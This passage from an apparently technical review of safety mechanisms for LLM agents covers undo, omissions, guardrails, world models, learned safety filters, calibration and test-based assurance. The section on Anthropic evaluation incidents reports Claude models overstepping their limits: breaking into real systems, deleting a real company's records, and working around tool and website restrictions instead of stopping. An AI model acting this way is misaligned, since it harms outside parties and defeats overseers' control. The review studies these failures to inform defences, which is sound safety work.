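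The guarantee also depends on what the severity score measures. If a repair deletes a customer's data without setting off an alert, the score does not rise and STRATUS keeps the change. SafeOpt had the same weakness when the muscle reading did not capture tissue damage. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts, so it does not cover a second hardware failure during the repair.

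### Calls that undo cannot reverse

Chen, Pan and colleagues say that perfect undo remains difficult, especially when a system interacts with the outside world. Even a small gap in coverage matters in a long task. Suppose each state-changing call independently has a 98% chance of being undoable, and a task includes 40 such calls, which means roughly 240 steps at SABER's rate of about one mutating step in six. The chance that all 40 calls can be undone is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance that at least one cannot. To reduce this to 5%, undo would have to cover 99.87% of calls.

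The result depends on the calls being independent. On average, each task has 0.8 calls without an undo. If no task has more than one, 80% of tasks are affected. If these calls are all in tasks where nothing can be undone, only 2% of tasks are affected, and a person could supervise those. A designer therefore needs to know which tools lack an undo as well as the overall percentage.

A call without an undo may still be correct. If the error rate is 1% both for calls with an undo and for calls without one, about 8 in every 1,000 tasks will include a mistake that cannot be undone.

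Designers can also overcount the covered calls, because a call can set off events that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's record by mistake, and the deletion triggers an e-mail telling the customer that the account is closed. The agent can restore the record from a backup, but it cannot recall the e-mail, and the customer may already have opened an account with a competitor. A designer who looked only at the database would have counted this deletion among the 98%.

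Staging would prevent this mistake because the system would hold back both the deletion and the e-mail until a check approved them. But staging does not work if the agent needs a response from outside before it can continue, such as a reply to the e-mail or confirmation of a booking. The agent could instead send a second e-mail correcting the first. That would reduce the harm, but it would not meet the STRATUS proof's requirement that the earlier state be restored exactly.

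### Required actions left undone

Permissions, confirmation and undo deal with actions the agent takes or proposes. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can also cause harm by omitting a necessary action, which they call an unfulfilled obligation. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key but fail to remove it afterwards. In a real run, an agent added a "remember me" feature to a backup program. The feature passed its tests, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login remained usable for too long.

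Feng and colleagues examined coding runs by two models on a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. They considered only runs that passed the functional tests and used another language model to label the cause of each security failure.

| Share of runs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe for any reason | 75.8% | 80.8% |
| Included a forbidden action | 33.5% | 30.0% |
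| Left an obligation unfulfilled | 45.6% | 56.9% |

Some runs had both problems. For GLM-5.3, subtracting the runs with a forbidden action from all unsafe runs leaves 50.8% of all runs, which even a guard that blocked every forbidden action would have missed. The exact split is less certain than the totals because it relies on a model's judgment of what the agent should have done.

Undo does not help with an omission, since there is no action to reverse. Stopping can also cause an omission. For example, if an agent decrypts a backup onto a shared machine and stops before deleting the readable copy, the copy stays there for others to find. Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only if the agent has nothing left to clean up or the environment cleans up for it.

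Designers can build some clean-up into the environment, for example by issuing keys that expire after an hour or using a sandbox that erases its files when it shuts down. But the missing session check belonged in the program the agent was writing, so no general clean-up rule would have added it. A person or another model has to detect the omission.

Current models are poor at finding unfulfilled obligations. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 240 runs, half of which had such obligations. The best model found 49% of the obligations, and no model gave exactly the right answer on more than 10% of all 240 runs. A guard model they trained on 40,000 artificial examples found 58% of the obligations and gave exactly the right answer on 22% of the runs. With its help, an agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

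### When the boundary was not there

An engineered assumption can also be false because someone built or configured the environment wrongly. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each evaluation, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Axios traced this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

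A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic described other missing safeguards. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it was reachable, and went on to delete records. In effect, only the network boundary had defined what was permitted, so when it failed, that definition failed too. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

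Anthropic then recreated features of the incidents in simulations. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Still, these rates suggest that there were few incidents more because the boundary rarely failed than because the models behave safely without it.

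Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to do the following:

- run cybersecurity evaluations offline by default, and verify this before each one
- check that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it does not
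- state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt
- monitor runs as they happen, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to conclude that what it sees is simulated. Anthropic added a classifier to its own evaluations, so the decision to stop no longer depends only on the model. The classifier blocks an attempt to escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

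Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) concerns a less severe but more ordinary problem. It groups the unintended actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

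The cases the report details arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The safety of these tasks depended on restrictions in websites and tools, and on the model stopping when it met one. In most cases, Claude could not complete the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A fallback policy protects an agent only if something invokes it, and these tasks largely relied on the model to do so. Limiting the agent to read-only calls would not have been enough either, because an agent can reach restricted data without changing anything.

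In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring measures. According to the PyTorchKR summary, clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the cases. But Anthropic notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines several defences, including further training and classifiers. An evaluation can often run offline, but an agent that fills in forms or collects data for a customer needs access to real websites.

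## What language agents could learn to assume

Designers can't make every action on the live internet reversible. When they can't build in the structure that a safety proof needs, an agent might learn it instead. Language models are trained on text that describes a huge number of commands, transactions and mistakes, so a model may be able to judge which situations carry similar harm, what an action will change, or when its own judgment is unreliable.

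### A distance that tracks harm

A smoothness bound needs a distance under which similar situations carry similar harm, and so does the local generalization that lets an agent reuse a mentor's answers. For text, the usual candidate is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Small edits are a hard test for any such distance:

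| Acceptable action | Nearly identical action | What the second one does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/tmp` | `rm -rf ~ /tmp` | Deletes the user's whole home folder |
| Delete orders where id = 7 | Delete orders where id > 7 | Deletes every later order |
| "We cannot approve the loan" | "We can approve the loan" | Commits the bank to lending |

Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, the first two commands score 0 and 1, and their embeddings are 0.02 apart. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least 50, so even from a completely harmless command, the agent can certify only commands within 0.02 of it. The smoothness assumption could be true and the agent could still be unable to expand beyond its seed set.

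A better distance would compare effects, such as how many records an action deletes and who receives a message. The two `rm` commands would then be far apart. But the agent can measure that distance only if it can already predict the effects, so it would need a model of the dynamics before it could rely on smoothness. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar obstacle for methods that sample several answers and treat wide disagreement in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. Unlike the equivalence of two sentences, the equivalence of two actions depends on their consequences in the task as well as their meaning.

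A guardrail trained on labelled examples learns which cases to treat as similar, and tests on unfamiliar cases show how well this generalizes. For *WebGuard* (2025), Zheng, Liao and colleagues had annotators label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences. Leading models of the time classified fewer than 60% of the actions correctly and recognized fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a small model on the labels raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It did worse on types of website missing from its training data. If a guardrail catches 76% of high-risk actions and its misses are independent, it has a 56% chance of missing at least one in a task with three.

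The best model reached 79.9% accuracy on *OSGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that operate a computer. *OSGuard* also tested DeAction, a guardrail introduced with a different benchmark. DeAction did better than a plain prompt to the same underlying model on ordinary runs, but worse on explicitly unsafe actions, where mistakes matter most. It was right on those actions only 35.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the plain prompt.

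### Predicting what an action will do

A language model can also serve as a world model, which predicts what the agent will see after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the simplest safety use as a gate that allows an action only if the predicted outcome is good. This resembles a shield, but a shield's guarantee requires a model with a known limit on its errors.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training an agent as a world model raised the accuracy of its explicit predictions about a computer terminal's responses from 69.9% to 78.3%. At the higher rate, ten predictions in a row would all be right about 9% of the time if errors were independent. But most wrong predictions are harmless, so safety depends on how often the model misses a dangerous effect.

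A model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it detects dangerous actions. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all 5. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on recorded runs and found a milder version of this problem. Models with fairly high accuracy still missed many risky actions, and their safety predictions became much worse when they had to predict further ahead.

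Dangerous effects are hard to learn partly because careful agents seldom produce them. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine learning experiments, includes failed runs in its training data because a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where its predictions are needed most. A developer can collect failed experiments with little harm, but not examples of leaked medical records or emptied bank accounts.

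Planning with a world model adds another bias, because the agent picks the plans that the model rates highest, including those it overrates. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in the strategy game Diplomacy, using a language model as the world model. When the model was not told the other players' moves, plans succeeded more often in its simulation than when the researchers replayed them in the real game engine. The models also misjudged the effects of actions that did not appear in the recorded data, which are the effects a safe explorer most needs to know.

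Zhao and colleagues then tested whether predictions made agents safer. In one setting, the agent could consult a world model but didn't have to follow its advice. In another, the world model checked every eligible action and could send it back for revision. They scored safety out of 100 on the digital tasks, and on the simulated household tasks they counted the runs that were both successful and confirmed safe.

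| Model | Digital tasks: no predictions | Advice only | With veto | Household tasks: no predictions | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The veto helped all four models on digital tasks but only one on household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens as acting without predictions on digital tasks, and about three times as many on household tasks. Some of the safety gain remained when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the content of the predictions, which suggests that part of the gain came from making the agent reconsider. Violations still occurred later in the run when they had verified the predictions in a sandbox. A veto can therefore be a useful precaution, but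 these results do not justify treating the world model as a well-calibrated model set.

### A learned safety filter

A guardrail that only blocks actions leaves the agent without a safe alternative. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, address this by adapting the safety filter from control theory, which replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Fisac, whose drone experiments used an earlier filter of this kind, is a co-author. The new filter has four parts:

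1. **A latent state z.** The language model encodes its recent observations and actions as a list of numbers, which stands in for the true state of the world.
2. **A margin.** This is the distance from failure, measured in outcomes rather than words. For a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cost of the cart.
3. **A safety value V(z).** This is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent does its best to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.
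4. **A value Q(z, a) for each action.** This is the safety value if the agent takes action a first. If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest Q.

One simulated shopping run shows why the filter has to look ahead. The budget was $50, the cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove five before checkout. An unguarded Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, and checked out at $118.98. Checking the total after each removal would have shown only progress, because it fell every time.

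The third removal was the fatal mistake. Before it, the agent could have kept the items costing $14.47 and $16.99, which total $31.46. Afterwards, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together. If only the total at checkout counts, the safety value fell from 18.54 to −0.99 at that step. A correct filter would have kept the $14.47 item and removed something else.

Pandya and colleagues trained their filter by reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from a small Llama model. In a shopping task, it met the budget for 7 of 8 starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, while Llama models without it met the budget for 4 or 5. In a driving task, where the filter received only a text description of the road, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's true position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning,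 prompted to act as the filter, succeeded in 39.5%.

They also tested a monitor that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before any crash, but it completed no more journeys than the unguarded agents. Adding a separately trained recovery policy helped little, because the monitor had learned to recognize only an immediate crash and warned too late. The new filter learned detection and recovery together, so it intervened while recovery was still possible.

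In control theory, a safety filter comes with a proof. If the dynamics and the state are known and V is exact, an agent that starts with V at zero or above always has an action that keeps it there. The proof does not carry over to the learned version for several reasons:

- **The value is approximate.** In the driving test, the monitor approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback policy then failed to recover.
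- **The text may not determine the state.** Two roads can have the same description although only one is safe. Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would have to keep every state consistent with the text out of danger, but their formulas assume a single state.
- **The formula averages over what happens next.** If an action leads with equal probability to states with values of 3 and −1, the average is 1. The filter can approve the action although it leads to unavoidable failure half the time.
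- **The simulator may be wrong.** Training requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

The results are good evidence that a filter should learn from consequences rather than from labels on single actions. But they measure average performance in the simulator used to train the filter, with a fixed definition of harm.

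### Estimating when a run will fail

An agent that can't predict specific harms might still be able to estimate when it is likely to fail. Lin and colleagues contrast these reliability estimates with shields. A shield gives a hard guarantee even if the agent is confidently wrong, but it requires a model of the environment and a safety rule that a program can check against that model. A reliability estimate requires neither, but it provides no guarantee. Lin and colleagues suggest using a shield for dangers that a designer can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls, and a reliability estimate to decide when the agent should ask a question or pause in all other cases. They found little work that combines the two.

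Estimates are calibrated if they match how often runs succeed, so that, for example, 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Multiplying calibrated estimates for each step does not always give a calibrated estimate for the whole run. Suppose a run has two steps, and the agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of success for each. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one of them succeeds each time.

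Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole run would succeed. Two models answered questions by searching documents, and two carried out simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps. The table gives stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
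| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four became more overconfident as the run went on, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 readings. For the two Qwen models, an average over all steps partly hides this, because their early underconfidence offsets their later overconfidence.

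On the household tasks, the step count predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence. For Llama, the step count ranked a moment from a successful run above one from a failed run 77% of the time, while stated confidence did so 29% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a monitor that relied on stated confidence would have done worse than chance. For Qwen, the figures were 76% and 53%. Stated confidence did somewhat better than the step count on the question-answering tasks, so a designer would have to test it separately for each use.

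In the household simulator, the first mistake came on average about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models' confidence in the mistaken action averaged over 84%. In about 60% of these runs the agent later recovered the lost progress, but no more than 10% went on to succeed. A confidence threshold fails to catch confident early mistakes like these, though the evidence comes from two small open models in one simulated environment.

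A separate model may do better. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a small model to read a coding agent's output and estimate, before the code runs, whether it will fail. The small model doesn't need access to the agent's internal state. But it learns from failures that the environment reports, such as a crash, and a command that deletes the wrong records can run without an error.

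Statistical guarantees for these estimates are also hard to extend to whole runs. Conformal methods usually assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, but each of an agent's steps depends on the ones before. Even if each step has a valid error limit, the limits add up over a run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet applied conformal prediction to safety monitoring for agents.

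### Asking, stopping and exploring

An agent can't use a single threshold on the probability of a mistake to decide when to ask the user, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose each has a 5% chance of happening, and asking the user counts as a loss of 1. If opening the wrong file is a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.1 and the agent should go ahead. If misdirecting the email is a loss of 200, the expected loss is 10 and the agent should ask.

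Agents often continue when they should not. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents showed a "yes-man" pattern: they proceeded even when they were uncertain about what they saw and what was physically possible. Some of Anthropic's agents similarly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Training that rewards only completed tasks gives an agent no reason to stop. Lin and colleagues report one remedy, by Pan and colleagues, that gives an agent credit for stopping in runs that would have failed and takes credit away for stopping in runs that would have succeeded.

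Task training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in simulated environments without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and states they discovered. Training on tasks reduced this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for one small model. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models often settled early on a fairly good option and spent the rest of their budget near it, and simple scripted strategies consistently beat them.

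Other agents check too much. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory tests to use on new candidates or on retesting promising ones. Three models used most of their tests on retesting, while another relied on single readings in one of the test settings. The models retested less when given a list of untried candidates. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), agents were better at judging when checking was worthwhile if the prompt stated the relevant probabilities.

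An agent's stated plans are a poor guide to what it will learn. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. They acted on their intention to explore, but its strength did not correlate with how rare or novel their chosen experiments were.

These exploration tests show that an agent can't be relied on to seek out information that would make its later actions safer, as SafeOpt does by trying potential expanders. They don't show that the agents are dangerous, because they penalize wasted trials rather than harm. One way around this unreliability is to divide the work as LoSBO does, with a Gaussian process choosing only among inputs that a separate rule has certified. A language model could propose experiments while a permission system or sandbox decides which ones may run. The model's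 poor judgment would then waste time without reducing safety, provided the permission system or sandbox is right.

### Assurance from test episodes

If no structural assumption is available, a developer can run the agent many times and count the harmful episodes. Suppose 1,000 independent test episodes produce none. If the true chance of harm per episode is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3,000 in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without harm.

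The episodes also have to be independent. If the 1,000 episodes are 50 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, they provide only 50 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper limit rises to 5.8%. Lin and colleagues allow for this in their household experiments by treating all runs of a game as a group when they calculate margins of error.

Choosing among versions of an agent weakens the evidence further. A version with a true harm rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version again on new episodes.

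The larger assumption is that deployment resembles the test. Suppose 1% of real episodes involve a situation that the test left out, such as a tool that silently sends messages to customers. All of those episodes could be harmful, so the upper limit for deployment is 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%, which is 13,000 harmful episodes in a million. More testing of the same kind can't bring this limit below 1%. The designer also has to guess the 1%, since the test can't show how often deployment will differ from it.

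Monitoring after release can reveal some of these departures. A standard statistical test is valid for one planned look at the data, but an operator may check after every episode. Lin and colleagues point to tests that stay valid however often someone looks. For example, to detect a harm rate above 0.1%, an operator can start a score at 1, multiply it by 10 after each harmful episode, and multiply it by about 0.991 after each harmless one. If the chance of harm in each episode is 0.1% or less regardless of what happened in earlier episodes, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

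Two harmful episodes among the first 179 are enough to reach 20 and set off the alarm. The method therefore suits wrong bookings, which a company can correct, but not harm that is unacceptable even once.
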